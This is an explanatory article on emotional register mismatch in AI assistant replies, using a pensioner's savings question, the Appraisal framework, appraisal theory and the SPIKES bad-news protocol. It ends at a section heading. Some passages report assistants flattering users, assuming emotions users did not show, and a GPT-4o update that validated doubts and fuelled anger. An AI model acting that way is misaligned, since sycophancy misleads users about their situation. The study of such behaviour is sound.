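# Emotional register mismatch in AI assistant replies: unwarranted positivity and reassurance

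## What is an emotional register mismatch?

Replies from AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude convey feeling as well as information. The emotional register of a reply is the kind and strength of feeling that its wording conveys, which may be cheer, sympathy, alarm or almost nothing. A register mismatch occurs when a reply expresses a different kind or strength of feeling than its content and reader warrant. Pra ising an unremarkable question is a mismatch, and so is comforting somebody who is not upset. A reply can also be too solemn or too flat. Expressed affect is the feeling a reader can find in the wording, whatever the system that produced it is like inside.

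### One question and four replies

Take a 66-year-old who writes: "I'm 66 and I have €84,000 in savings. If I withdraw €1,000 a month, how long will it last?" Nothing in the message suggests worry or delight. Ignoring interest and inflation, €84,000 divided by €1,000 is 84 months, so the money lasts seven years and runs out at 73. An assistant could give that answer in any of these ways:

| Reply | Wording |
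|---|---|
| Cheerful | "Great question! Your savings will last a full seven years. What a wonderful cushion, and good on you for planning ahead!" |
| Soothing | "First, take a breath. Money worries can feel overwhelming, and you're not alone in this. Your savings will last about seven years. Be gentle with yourself today." |
| Flat | "84 months (7 years)." |
| Fitting | "About seven years, leaving out interest and inflation, so the money would run out when you're 73. Many people live well past that, so it matters what other income you'll have. If you tell me about your pension, I can work out a slower rate of withdrawal." |

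All four replies give the correct figure. The cheerful reply presents it as good news, which is odd because the money runs out at age 73. The soothing reply would suit a frightened person, but this user isn't frightened. The flat reply would suit someone checking a spreadsheet, but it is slightly inadequate for someone who has mentioned being 66, because it gives the date the money runs out without any emphasis.

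The fitting reply conveys mild concern without being especially warm, mostly by dwelling on the awkward date. It therefore differs from the flat reply partly in information, but choosing which facts to dwell on is also one way a writer shows concern. Wording alone can make a substantial difference too. "Only about seven years, unfortunately" adds no information to "7 years" but comes closer to what the situation calls for.

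Real assistants have given replies similar to the soothing one. 9to5Mac described GPT-5.2 Instant, a ChatGPT model that OpenAI updated in March 2026, as overbearing at times and prone to unwarranted assumptions about users' intentions or emotions, with phrases such as "Stop. Take a breath." According to Entrepreneur's *ChatGPT's New Update Will 'Reduce the Cringe' Factor*, users complained on Reddit that they felt "infantilized" when ChatGPT assumed they were panicking and they only wanted information. Because people choose whether to post complaints, these show that the problem occurs but are weak evidence of how often.

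### Direction, strength and target

Warranted affect is the kind and strength of feeling that fits both the facts and the person addressed. If the savings would last the same seven years but belonged to a 66-year-old who has a generous pension and wants to spend them on travel, a cheerful answer would be fine.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Praise*, use this comparison to measure one particular feeling, praise. They estimate how much praise a reply contains and subtract their estimate of how much the situation warrants. More praise is warranted when a user's contribution is better than one would expect from that user. A five-year-old who gets a simple sum right can fairly receive strong encouragement, but an engineer who gets a similar sum right doesn't warrant praise. If a reply contains less praise than the situation warrants, they set the result to zero because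 they measure only excess. A measure of register mismatch needs to keep negative results, since a reply can also express too little of a feeling.

Suppose readers score the feeling a reply expresses about the facts from −3 (grave) to +3 (delighted), and the savings case warrants mild concern, −1. (These numbers are invented.) The cheerful reply might score +2, which is three points too positive. The flat reply scores 0, which is one point too positive, so flatness about bad news errs in the same direction as cheer. A reply that spoke of a devastating shortfall would score −3, which is two points too negative. Real replies can err in this direction too. In *More than Decision Support* (2026), which followed patients who used language models while seeking healthcare, one participant recorded that an answer about an ear infection and coffee had made her condition "sound so serious".

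A single scale cannot place the soothing reply, though, because its warmth is positive but its premise, that the reader is suffering, is negative. The reply gets the target wrong, meaning the thing the feeling is about. "What a wonderful cushion" is about the facts, "Good on you for planning ahead" is about the person, and "Money worries can feel overwhelming" is about the person's feelings, which in this case the assistant made up. A reply can get one target right and another wrong, for instance by reporting the seven years soberly and then praising the user's foresight effusively. Vennemeyer and colleagues divide praise more finely, into praise of the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought through this carefully") and the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). They leave out remarks like "I understand why you feel that way", which validate an emotion without evaluating anybody.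 Martin and White's Appraisal framework, from linguistics, is a more general scheme for sorting such language.

Reassurance can also be a mismatch because it comes too early. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), an audit of models whose parameters are public, lists a trait called premature reassurance, which means soothing the user with statements like "you'll be fine" before reflecting the emotion or gathering any context. It lists the risks as minimising the user's distress and cutting short what they might have gone on to disclose. In the savings case, the assistant can't tell whether reassurance is warranted until it knows about the pension, which is a decent argument for keeping the register modest and asking.

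Vennemeyer and colleagues accept that judging what a situation warrants is normative and varies with culture and setting. They asked two American schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, to mark excessive praise without any training in the scheme. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the teachers agreed with each other at 0.58 and with the researchers at 0.45 on average. This is enough agreement to show that the teachers and researchers were seeing roughly the same thing, but too little to treat every borderline reply as right or wrong. The definition works best on gaps as wide as the one in the cheerful reply.

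### Contingency

Now keep the question and change only the amount of money. Researchers call two prompts that differ in a single fact a minimal pair, and here there are three such prompts:

| Savings | At €1,000 a month | Age when the money runs out | Fitting register |
|---|---|---|---|
| €24,000 | 2 years | 68 | Clear concern |
| €84,000 | 7 years | 73 | Mild concern |
| €480,000 | 40 years | 106 | Relaxed, even pleased |

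An assistant that congratulates everyone on a wonderful cushion gets the last row right, and somebody who saw only that exchange would rightly find nothing to object to. The fault appears when the three replies are compared and the congratulations are the same in each. Contingency is the degree to which expressed affect changes when the content changes. This assistant has none, but readers can't tell that from a single reply.

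Whether a tone changes with the facts doesn't fully determine whether it fits them. A tone could follow the facts and still be too positive throughout. Some parts of tone can also stay constant without harm. Politeness, for example, fits all three rows because it doesn't comment on the savings. The problem is expressed feelings that imply a judgment about the content or the reader but don't change when the content does.

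Sympathetic replies can be as formulaic as cheerful ones. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, sorted the language of supportive replies from six models into ten tactics, such as validating a feeling, paraphrasing the person's message or giving advice. They found that whatever the person has said, the models tend to paraphrase and validate first, then alternate between advice or information and renewed support. Readers liked this templated empathy, but the researchers suggest that people may notice the pattern only after repeated use. They also argue that using one template across many contexts implies some insensitivity to context almost by definition.

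That argument has two weaknesses. The replies did refer back to what each person had written, so their content varied even when their sequence stayed the same. Every post in the study also came from someone seeking support, so a sympathetic tone throughout was partly appropriate. A repeated template is a reason to suspect low contingency, but proving it would require posts that warrant different feelings, or different strengths of the same feeling. Users do notice something like a template, though. The patient with the ear infection in *More than Decision Support* compared the model to a player who "just repeats the same lines to everyone".

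### Sycophancy, factual error and toxic positivity

People often discuss unwarranted cheer under the heading of sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of truth or good judgement. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes three conditions that a reply must meet to count as sycophantic. The user must have expressed or implied a belief, preference, assumption or self-image, the reply must shift towards it, and the shift must make the reply less honest about evidence, for example by dropping a correction or a caveat. According to the paper, a friendly tone alone does not meet the second condition, and warmth or empathy does not meet the third.

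The cheerful savings reply doesn't meet the first condition for sycophancy, because the 66-year-old offered no opinion to flatter. If the message had been "€84,000 should see me through retirement at €1,000 a month, right?", the reply "Absolutely, you're all set!" would have been sycophantic. "Yes, that is sufficient" would have been just as sycophantic, because sycophancy doesn't depend on a cheerful tone. It doesn't have to be pleasant, either. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a GPT-4o update that the company began to withdraw within days. Besides flattering users, the updated model validated their doubts and fuelled their anger.

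Praise is hard to classify. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats sycophantic agreement and sycophantic praise as separate behaviours, and Vennemeyer and colleagues point out that a model can disagree with a user and overpraise them in the same reply. They call excessive praise sycophantic whether or not it misleads anyone. Under the test that Li and colleagues propose, groundless praise is sycophantic only if it also makes the reply less honest about evidence. The tidier approach is to treat all unearned praise as a register mismatch and call it sycophancy only when it sacrifices some truth or judgement.

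Factual error is easier to separate from register mismatch. All four savings replies are accurate, and three of them miss the register. A reply can also have a fitting tone but the wrong sum, as in "About nine years, so until you're 75, which is worth planning for now." A test that marks only the number would pass the cheerful reply and fail this one. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), the announcement of the update that followed the "take a breath" complaints, describes tone, relevance and conversational flow as problems that benchmarks do not always show. The distinction is not always clear, however. "Wonderful cushion" is an evaluation, and it could lead a reader to believe that their retirement is secure, although every checkable statement in the reply is true.

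Toxic positivity, an idea from psychology, is broader than incongruent positivity. *Incongruent Positivity* (Almajed and ALdayel, 2026) describes toxic positivity as a general norm that overemphasises positive emotions and ignores negative ones, which researchers often study as a way of coping. The paper defines incongruent positivity as positive support that dismisses, minimises or is unrealistic about a person's problem. In one of its examples, a person who has failed a test three times and feels hopeless is told that self-belief will make everything work out. Incongruent positivity is a fault in a particular reply, so a reader can identify it in a transcript without attributing an outlook on life to the software. Register mismatch is broader than incongruent positivity because it also includes replies that are too grave or too flat, and the user need not be in distress.

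### How an assistant is made

Developers build an assistant in stages, most of which can affect its tone. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. The resulting model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives one such model the opening of a sentence about the US president in 2006. The model supplies George W. Bush, then continues with loosely related fragments of web text.

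Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant. Developers first train it on example replies to teach it the question-and-answer format. They then collect preference data, records of which of two replies people liked better, and use them to train a reward model, a second model that scores replies. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely. Lambert describes this preference stage as largely a matter of style and compares a blunt and a supportive answer to a user who is panicking about a presentation. The blunt answer contains "You'll be fine", so a reply can offer reassurance without warmth. Companies combine several reward signals. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the reply, among others, and notes that their relative weighting affects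 the assistant's behaviour.

The last factor, the system prompt, requires no training. It is a set of instructions that the developer places before the conversation, and Lawfare notes that it generally specifies the model's tone. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) contains four system prompts that differ in warmth. The coolest forbids emotional language and supportive commentary. The warmest tells the model to treat every user as someone who needs emotional support, and to be nurturing "in every single response". Each prompt sets the register before the user asks anything. A model that followed the coolest prompt would give the 66-year-old something close to the flat reply, and one that followed the warmest would give something close to the soothing reply.

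## How can we tell which feeling a reply expresses and which one is warranted?

To spot a mismatch, a reader has to judge both the feeling the reply expresses and the feeling the situation warrants. Ideally the reader judges the situation first, because a fluent, cheerful reply can make cheer seem natural. Linguists have a detailed scheme for analyzing the words, and psychologists have a theory of how situations give rise to emotions. Both apply reasonably well to chatbot replies, though neither was designed for them.

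### The Appraisal framework

We can classify the words in a reply with the Appraisal framework, which grew out of an Australian literacy project on workplace and secondary-school writing in the early 1990s. Martin and White (2005), in *The Language of Evaluation*, divide it into three systems. Attitude covers the evaluation itself. Engagement covers how much room a writer leaves for other views, as in "it should last" instead of "it will last". Graduation covers strength and precision, as in "a bit tight", "desperately tight" or "about seven years".

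Attitude has three branches. Affect covers emotions, such as worry or relief. Judgement covers evaluations of people and their behaviour, either for how capable, determined or unusual they are or for how honest and ethical they are. Appreciation covers evaluations of things, such as a savings balance or a question. "Affect" is narrower here than "expressed affect", which covers all three branches. For example, a reader can infer pleasure from "a wonderful cushion" even though the phrase names no emotion. Martin and White treat judgement and appreciation as feelings that communities have turned into shared standards of conduct and value.

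Writers can state an evaluation or leave readers to supply it. Martin and White call these inscribed and invoked attitude, and they rank the options by how much freedom they leave the reader. "The shortfall is worrying" states the evaluation. "At 73 you'd drive off a cliff" provokes one through a metaphor. "The money lasts only seven years" flags one, because "only" implies that someone expected more. "The money runs out when you're 73" only states a fact, but most readers will supply the worry themselves.

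Stated evaluations also affect how readers interpret the facts around them. In one of the book's examples, an essay about painted school doors in an Aboriginal community, the word "achievement" could pass as neutral when it first appears, but after a run of praise it is plainly a compliment. Similarly, "seven years" sounds more positive when it follows "Great question!"

Praise can sound insincere even when nobody can point to an untrue statement in it. Martin and White discuss a letter to a film magazine whose writer calls the magazine brilliant and describes how its arrival lifted a bad mood, but gives almost no reason for the praise. They found the letter gratuitous and inauthentic, and half suspected that the magazine's staff had written it, though they admitted they had no evidence. They objected to the manner of the praise and what it was aimed at, not to positivity alone. "Great question!"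 has much the same problem, because it gives no reason for the praise.

### Field, mode and tenor

The same words can be fine in one setting and odd in another, so the scheme needs a way to describe settings. Martin and White take theirs from the linguist M.A.K. Halliday, whose followers use "register" more broadly than in "emotional register", to cover the whole relation between language and its social context. They describe this relation with three variables. Field is the activity, mode is the channel of communication, and tenor is who is taking part and how they are related to one another.

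In the savings case, the field is retirement budgeting, which involves figures and has serious consequences for the person asking. The mode is typed text, so the wording alone has to convey any warmth or concern. The tenor is roughly that of a knowledgeable stranger answering an older adult.

Tenor matters most for feeling. Drawing on the linguist Cate Poynton, Martin and White split it into power and solidarity. Power affects who gets to express feelings, which ones, and how strongly, while solidarity affects how many subjects two people can exchange feelings about. People who have just met might appreciate the weather. Later they judge politicians, and they share emotional reactions to family and friends only as they become close.

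By that account, the soothing reply skips several stages because it opens by discussing the user's inner life. The cheerful reply's problem has more to do with power and, like the first, is unrelated to the sum. "Good on you for planning ahead" is what a teacher might write on a pupil's homework, and a bank clerk who said it to a 66-year-old customer would sound patronising.

### The four savings replies, phrase by phrase

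The table applies the framework to the four replies from the savings example. A plus marks a positive evaluation, and a minus marks a negative one.

| Reply | Phrase | Attitude and its target | Stated or implied | Engagement and Graduation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheerful | "Great question!" | Appreciation (+) of the question | Stated; also implies praise of the user | Exclamation adds force |
| | "will last a full seven years" | Appreciation (+) of the savings | Implied | "Full" makes the figure sound larger; no conditions |
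| | "What a wonderful cushion" | Appreciation (+) of the savings | Stated; the metaphor also implies safety | High force; no room for another view |
| | "good on you for planning ahead!" | Judgement (+) of the user | Stated | Exclamation adds force |
| Soothing | "First, take a breath" | Affect (−), the user's supposed panic | Implied | Direct command |
| | "Money worries can feel overwhelming" | Affect (−), the user's supposed worry | Stated, as a generality | "Can" leaves some room; "overwhelming" has high force |
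| | "you're not alone in this" | Affect (−), the user's supposed loneliness | Implied | Denies a thought the user never expressed |
| | "will last about seven years" | None | | "About" softens the figure |
| | "Be gentle with yourself today" | Affect (−), the user's supposed distress | Implied | Direct command |
| Flat | "84 months (7 years)" | None, though a reader may supply concern | | Bare assertion |
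| Fitting | "About seven years, leaving out interest and inflation" | None | | Softened, with conditions |
| | "the money would run out when you're 73" | Appreciation (−) of the savings | Implied | "Would" keeps it conditional |
| | "Many people live well past that" | Appreciation (−) of the savings | Implied | "Well" adds a little force |
| | "it matters what other income you'll have" | Appreciation of the other income as important | Stated | Low force |
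| | "I can work out a slower rate of withdrawal" | Appreciation (+) of the prospects | Implied | "If" and "can" leave the choice open |

The replies differ in what they evaluate as well as in warmth. The cheerful reply makes three positive evaluations and supports none of them. The soothing reply never evaluates the savings. It mostly implies that the user is distressed, which is hard to object to because the user can't easily quote a sentence that calls them panicky.

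The fitting reply contains only one mild evaluation, so a program that counted emotional words would rate it about as cold as the flat reply. This makes the gap hard to measure automatically.

None of the four replies attributes an emotion to the assistant, as "I'm delighted" or "I'm sorry to hear that" would. A search for first-person feelings would therefore find no problem in any of them.

### How far annotators agree

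Other readers might fill in that table differently. Imamovic, Knierim and colleagues (2026) tested how consistently people and language models apply the Attitude categories in *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs*. Over a semester they trained 24 linguistics students, who then labelled every sentence in 22 transcripts of TED talks, two students to a talk. A researcher experienced in the framework labelled a random sample of 440 sentences, and the team treated those labels as correct. Three openly available models, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, did the same task.

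The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which again puts chance at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

| Who is compared | Evaluative or not | Affect | Judgement | Appreciation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students with each other | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| Students and the researcher | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Each model with the researcher | 0.30–0.35 | 0.37–0.47 | 0.23–0.33 | 0.30–0.33 |

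These figures are low. The models matched the researcher better than the students did in every category of Attitude, but not well enough to make a single label reliable. The team also reported F-scores, which combine the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels it finds. A perfect score is 1. The models scored 0.73 to 0.74 on affect, 0.42 to 0.49 on appreciation and 0.26 to 0.32 on judgement. They tended to label everything as affect, and they found at most 22% of the judgements. Extra training raised one model's F-score to 0.77, but only on the yes-or-no question of whether a sentence evaluates anything. When the retrained model had to sort sentences into categories that could overlap, it scored 0.17 on affect.

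One student labelled "I think it's been a weird 100 years" as appreciation and another labelled it as judgement, presumably because "weird" usually describes people. Students also disagreed over implied evaluations and over long sentences that contained more than one evaluation. Some of the disagreement arose because none of the annotators was a native speaker of English and the pairs never met to settle their differences. Imamovic and colleagues also cite Read and Carroll's 2012 study of book reviews, in which two annotators discussed their disagreements halfway through and reached F-scores of 0.52 for affect, 0.59 for judgement and 0.57 for appreciation. Judgement was the easiest category in that study, so its difficulty in the TED talks may have more to do with the talks or the students than with the category.

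Some of the categories are also unsettled. In *Reworking the appraisal framework in ESL research*, Ngo and Unsworth (2015) applied the framework to discussions among Vietnamese graduate students in Sydney and had difficulty classifying surprise. The original scheme treats surprise as a form of insecurity, a negative feeling, but one student was surprised to get high marks and obviously pleased. Ngo and Unsworth suggest treating surprise as a hint of some other feeling, which has to be identified from context. Martin and White themselves describe their map of feelings as a set of hypotheses.

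These results matter somewhat less for register mismatch than they first appear to. The students and models had to choose a category for each evaluation, but nobody asked them whether it was positive or negative, which is usually what makes a tone seem wrong. Two people who disagree over whether "Great question!" is appreciation or judgement will probably both see that it's positive and unsupported. The models also date from 2024 and 2025 and are well behind the best systems of late 2026. Still, confusing judgement with appreciation means mistaking the target of an evaluation, and the target is the main thing wrong with the soothing reply. Imamovic and colleagues recommend asking annotators to mark the exact words behind each label and telling them whether to count implied evaluations, both of which take little effort. It would also help to use several readers and report how often they agree.

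### What the situation calls for

The most useful starting point for judging which feeling a situation warrants is cognitive appraisal theory, which holds that emotions arise from a person's assessment of an event. According to the psychologist Agnes Moors, all versions of the theory assume that situations are linked to emotional responses in regular ways, and that a mental process of assessment causes the link. The theory explains why one event can produce different emotions. Zhan, Ong and Li (2023), in *Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models*, give the example of losing a job. Someone who blames their own avoidable mistakes may feel regret, someone who blames an unfair boss will be angry, and someone whose workplace was toxic may be relieved.

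Theorists disagree about which assessments matter. Richard Lazarus separated primary assessments, about whether an event bears on a person's goals and helps or hinders them, from secondary assessments, about who is to blame, whether the person can cope and whether things are likely to improve. In a 1985 study, Craig Smith and Phoebe Ellsworth distinguished emotions by pleasantness, certainty, effort, attention, control and responsibility. Klaus Scherer proposed a sequence in which, according to the textbook chapter *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, people first check whether an event is relevant to them and later consider its cause, its likely outcome, whether it helps or harms their goals, and how urgent it is. Zhan and colleagues used a condensed list of 24 dimensions.

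The lists overlap enough to yield a workable set of questions, which the next table puts to the savings case.

| Question | Answer in the savings case | Effect on the warranted feeling |
|---|---|---|
| Is it relevant to the person's goals? | Yes, it concerns income in old age | Some feeling is in order |
| Does it help or harm them? | Probably harm, since many people live well past 73 | The feeling is negative |
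| How certain is it? | The date is fairly firm; hardship is not, because the pension is unknown | Concern, but not grief |
| Can the person control it? | Largely: at €500 a month the money lasts 14 years, until 80 | The concern is mild |
| Is anyone responsible for a wrong? | No | No anger or blame |
| Is it urgent? | There are seven years' warning, though each withdrawal uses some up | No alarm |

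The result is mild concern with a practical slant, which the fitting reply conveys. The questions are more useful for explaining why the feeling should change with the facts. Savings of €24,000 would warrant stronger concern because they leave less warning and less room to adjust, while a generous pension would change the answer about harm. If a dishonest adviser had taken half the money, somebody would be responsible and some indignation would be warranted.

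The questions work as a checklist, but they can't determine exactly how strong a feeling should be, and the answers can support both positive and negative feelings. Shuman, Sander and Scherer (2013) argue that events can be positive or negative in several separate ways, including whether they are pleasant, whether they serve a person's goals and whether they are morally good. This fits the common experience of mixed feelings. Saving €84,000 may well be something to be proud of and may still not be enough. A reply could acknowledge both, as long as the praise doesn't obscure the date.

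Early evidence on whether models can make these assessments is mostly of historical interest, because it concerns systems that companies have since replaced. In *Investigating Large Language Models' Perception of Emotion Using Appraisal Theory*, Yongsatianchot, Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella (2023) gave three OpenAI models 18 short stressful stories, such as criticism from colleagues or a close friend moving away. The models' ratings often rose and fell over the course of a story as people's did. But the models were poor at telling more controllable stories from less controllable ones, and throughout they rated the situations as less controllable than people did. An assistant with that weakness would tend to overstate the danger in the savings case.

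Zhan and colleagues (2023) found that ChatGPT could explain its assessments of Covid-related Reddit posts about as well as trained annotators, while open models did much worse. *Emotionally Numb or Empathetic?* (Huang, Lam and colleagues, 2023) compared seven models with 1,266 people who imagined themselves in upsetting situations and rated their emotions before and after. The models' ratings mostly shifted in the expected direction, though not by the same amounts as people's.

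*Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (Ruder, Uusberg and Sirts, 2025) reports a stronger test. It used 1,200 descriptions of real events, written by people who had rated their own experience on 21 dimensions. An early version of GPT-4 guessed those ratings slightly better than individual human readers did. But when the researchers combined the ratings of five readers and compared them with five combined answers from GPT-4, the readers did better on most dimensions.

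None of these studies examined the tone of an ordinary reply, and a model that can rate a situation correctly may still reply to it cheerfully. But the results suggest that an assistant that calls the savings a wonderful cushion can probably recognise that running out of money at 73 is bad.

### Fitting, kind and useful

Cognitive appraisal theory describes what people feel, even when they have the facts wrong. If the 66-year-old had miscalculated and thought the money would last 17 years, they might be quite content, and the theory would explain why. To judge which feeling is warranted, we also need a standard of correctness.

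In *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), the philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson call an emotion fitting when it presents its object accurately. Fear presents something as dangerous, so fear of a harmless spider doesn't fit. An emotion can go wrong in shape, by being the wrong kind, or in size, by being too strong or too weak. Shape and size correspond to the kind and strength of feeling in a reply.

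The fallacy in their title is concluding that an emotion doesn't fit because it would be wrong to feel it. If a rival has something good that you lack, envy fits the situation, even if its pettiness is a reason not to feel it. A similar mistake is easy to make with assistants, by reasoning that the news must be presented as good because it would be unkind to frighten the person. Kindness is a good reason to word the news carefully, but it isn't evidence about how long €84,000 will last.

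This suggests taking the two questions in order. The first is which feeling fits the facts, based on accurate answers to the checklist. The second is how much of that feeling to express, and how, given what would be kind and useful to the reader. Somebody who has just come home from a funeral may need the figure today and the discussion of pensions next week. People who deliver bad news for a living have methods for this kind of timing. The reader's needs can justify softening, delaying or omitting the concern, but not expressing delight, because that would imply that the facts are good.

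An assistant can often encourage someone to act by being positive about something that deserves it. The pensioner, for example, has seven years, which is plenty of time to change a withdrawal rate. A critic could argue that usefulness should win anyway, so an upbeat answer that makes the pensioner more likely to act is justified whether or not it fits. There may be cases where only unfounded cheer would persuade someone to act, and the standard doesn't settle what to do in them. Under the standard, though, the assistant would still be giving a false impression in exchange for a benefit, and somebody would have to show that the benefit exists.

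### Culture, preference and machines without feelings

One objection to any such standard is that cultures differ in how directly people speak and in what they feel. Martin and White recall eating with British and Australian colleagues in a Seattle restaurant when the waiter sat down and, unasked, described his reactions to dishes on the menu. They found this intrusive, though he meant it as friendly service. A reply full of warm remarks could divide readers in the same way.

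Culture also affects the assessments that underlie emotions. According to *Cognitive Appraisal Theory*, theorists think simple assessments, such as those of pleasantness and novelty, may be universal, while those of morality and responsibility vary more. In Scherer's research, for example, people in Africa reported more immorality than others across a range of emotions.

This limits the standard but doesn't invalidate it. The savings case depends very little on blame or morality, but it does depend on what counts as harm. Running out of money at 73 may be less serious in a place where adult children routinely support their parents. That is a fact about the person's circumstances, and an assistant can ask about it. Directness mostly affects expression. A blunt "You'll be out of money at 73" and a heavily softened version can convey the same evaluation, and both are compatible with mild concern.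 The harder problem is that readers from different places may hear different strengths of feeling in the same words. Researchers testing tone would therefore do well to use readers who resemble the users, and to report who those readers were.

*Cognitive Appraisal Theory* lists personality and motives among the things that shape how people assess an event, so one 66-year-old may want emotional support while another wants just a number. Warranted affect takes the person addressed into account, so the standard can allow for these differences. If the user writes "just the figure, please", then "84 months (7 years)" is a good reply, since leaving out a feeling at someone's request doesn't misrepresent anything. A request for an upbeat tone is harder to handle, because the assistant can be upbeat about what the user can still change, but the request doesn't change how much the user has saved.

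More often the user states no preference, and the assistant has to guess from a couple of sentences. People are not especially good at this. In the study by Ruder and colleagues, readers guessed how a stranger had assessed an event. On a five-point scale, their typical error was 1.23 points for how pleasant the event was and 1.84 for whether the person had accepted its consequences. Both readers and GPT-4 did better with longer descriptions, which is another reason for a modest tone when a message is as short as the savings question.

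Finally, we can ask whether the feeling in a reply is warranted even if the assistant has no feelings. The Appraisal framework classifies wording, and wording conveys evaluations whether or not the speaker feels anything. Martin and White mention Data, the android in *Star Trek* who has no emotions yet sometimes expresses fascination with human oddities. Viewers understand these remarks and could argue about whether the oddities deserved them. Similarly, "a wonderful cushion" misdescribes the savings whether it comes from a delighted friend, a bored clerk or a language model.

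The objection does apply to phrases about the speaker's own emotions, such as "I'm heartbroken for you," which is true only if the speaker feels that way. "That's a hard thing to find out at 66" is a judgment about the news, so a reader can check it against the facts without knowing what happens inside the assistant. An assistant that expresses concern this way can meet the standard even if it feels nothing.

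## How do skilled people deliver bad news?

Cancer doctors often deliver bad news, and many have had to teach themselves how. In a survey at a 1998 meeting of American cancer specialists, more than three-quarters of respondents said they delivered bad news at least five times a month. About four in ten had neither taken a course in it nor sat in while a colleague did it. *SPIKES* (Baile, Buckman and colleagues, 2000) reports these figures and presents a six-step protocol for delivering bad news. The paper remains the most frequently accessed article in its journal.

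Most respondents (58%) thought the hardest part was being honest without taking away hope. Psychologists in the 1970s found that people are reluctant to pass on bad news, partly because they feel responsible for it and fear that the hearer will think badly of them. They are more reluctant when the hearer already seems upset. Baile and colleagues warn that doctors who feel uncomfortable may avoid the subject or sound more optimistic than the facts allow.

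"SPIKES—A Six-Step Protocol for Delivering Bad News" defines bad news as information that seriously and adversely affects a person's view of their future, so whether something is bad news depends on what the person expected. A patient who thinks she has strained a muscle is likely to be shocked to hear that her cancer has returned. Similarly, hearing that their savings will last seven years is bad news for a 66-year-old who was counting on 20, but tells nothing new to one who had already worked it out.

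### The six steps of SPIKES

**Setting.** The doctor finds a private place, sits down, silences the phone and rehearses the conversation, including how to respond if the patient cries or gets angry. The patient decides who else should be there. Sitting down shows that the doctor isn't in a hurry. McCollom and Tsang (2026), in *Reflecting on 25 years of SPIKES*, add that doctors should be open about how much time they have. The tone is calm and attentive, and nobody has mentioned the results yet.

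The **perception** step follows the rule "before you tell, ask." The doctor might ask what the patient has heard so far, or why they think they had the scan. The answer shows how far the news will be from what the patient expects, and whether they have misunderstood something or are engaging in wishful thinking. A neutral tone makes sense while asking, since obvious cheer or gloom would give away the result or misrepresent it.

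In the next step, the invitation, the doctor asks how much the patient wants to know, which lets the patient influence the timing of the news. In an American survey published in 1982, 96% of respondents wanted to be told if they had cancer, and 85% wanted a realistic estimate of how long they had to live if the outlook was grave. But some patients cope by avoiding details, and the doctor can offer to answer their questions later or to speak to a relative.

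**Knowledge.** The doctor starts with a short warning, such as "I'm sorry to tell you that…", then gives the facts in plain words and small pieces, pausing to check that the patient has understood. The tone should be sober but not brutal. Baile and colleagues advise against bluntly telling patients that they have very bad cancer and will die without immediate treatment, because this can leave them isolated and angry. They also advise against saying that nothing more can be done, which is usually false because doctors can still treat pain and other symptoms.

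The best wording for the warning is debatable. According to *Self-assessment of residents in breaking bad news; skills and barriers*, patients dislike it when doctors call their news "unfortunate" or "bad", and "serious news" is a better term. A doctor can call a result serious without telling the patient how to feel about it.

**Emotions.** The doctor responds to the patient's feelings only after giving the news. He looks for signs of emotion, silently names the emotion, works out its cause, and then says something that connects the two. In the paper's example, a doctor tells a patient that her chemotherapy doesn't seem to be working and that the tumour has grown. The patient cries and says she had been afraid of this. The doctor moves his chair closer, pauses, and says he knows this isn't what she wanted to hear and wishes the news were better.

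The doctor sympathizes without suggesting that the scan might be wrong or that the growth is nothing to worry about. CancerNetwork quoted Robert Buckman, one of the protocol's developers, as saying that the aim is to "put space between us (the messenger) and the message", so that the messenger can be supportive even when the message is bad. The doctor also responds to an emotion that the patient has shown. If the patient is silent, under the protocol the doctor asks an open question before offering sympathy. The soothing savings reply, by contrast, comforts the user before giving the figure, though the user has shown no sign of distress.

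Just over half of the survey respondents expected this step to be the hardest. Baile and colleagues think it's difficult to discuss other matters until the emotion has subsided, so the patient's reaction should determine how long the step lasts.

**Strategy and summary.** Finally, the doctor asks whether the patient is ready to discuss a plan. If so, they go through the options together and the doctor checks for misunderstandings. The tone can become more hopeful here if the hope is for something achievable, such as good pain control. McCollom and Tsang likewise think doctors reassure patients by discussing achievable goals. The cheerful reply about savings starts with reassurance and never gets to a plan.

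Some conversations don't need all six steps, but the ones a doctor uses should stay in order.

### Forecasting the news

SPIKES sets out what doctors should do, while conversation analysts study recordings of real conversations in detail. In *Bad News, Good News*, Maynard (2003) used this approach to study how people give and receive news in everyday conversation and in clinics.

Maynard's case for giving a warning goes back to *On "realization" in everyday life* (1996), which the SPIKES paper cites. *Delivering bad news in emergency care medicine* (Maynard, 2017) compares three strategies. Forecasting gives the hearer an early sign that bad news is coming, stalling keeps them in suspense, and bluntness gives them no preparation. Forecasting seems to work better because the hearer can start to work out the news before the speaker confirms it. After stalling or bluntness, people are more likely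 to deny the news, blame somebody or take it as a joke.

This suggests another fault in the cheerful savings reply. "Great question! Your savings will last a full seven years" is also a forecast, but of good news. A reader who trusts the tone will start to relax and may then miss that the money runs out at 73.

One way to forecast is to ask for the other person's view first. According to *The Role of Health Care Communication in Treatment Outcomes*, clinicians who do this can help terminally ill patients put the bad news into words themselves before hearing the clinical opinion. An Indian protocol called BREAKS is similar. A doctor who starts from what the patient already knows may only have to confirm the news, as Ciccarese, Drago and colleagues (2025) explain in *How to Effectively Communicate Dismal Diagnoses in Dermatology and Venereology*.

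### When an optimistic ending is a courtesy

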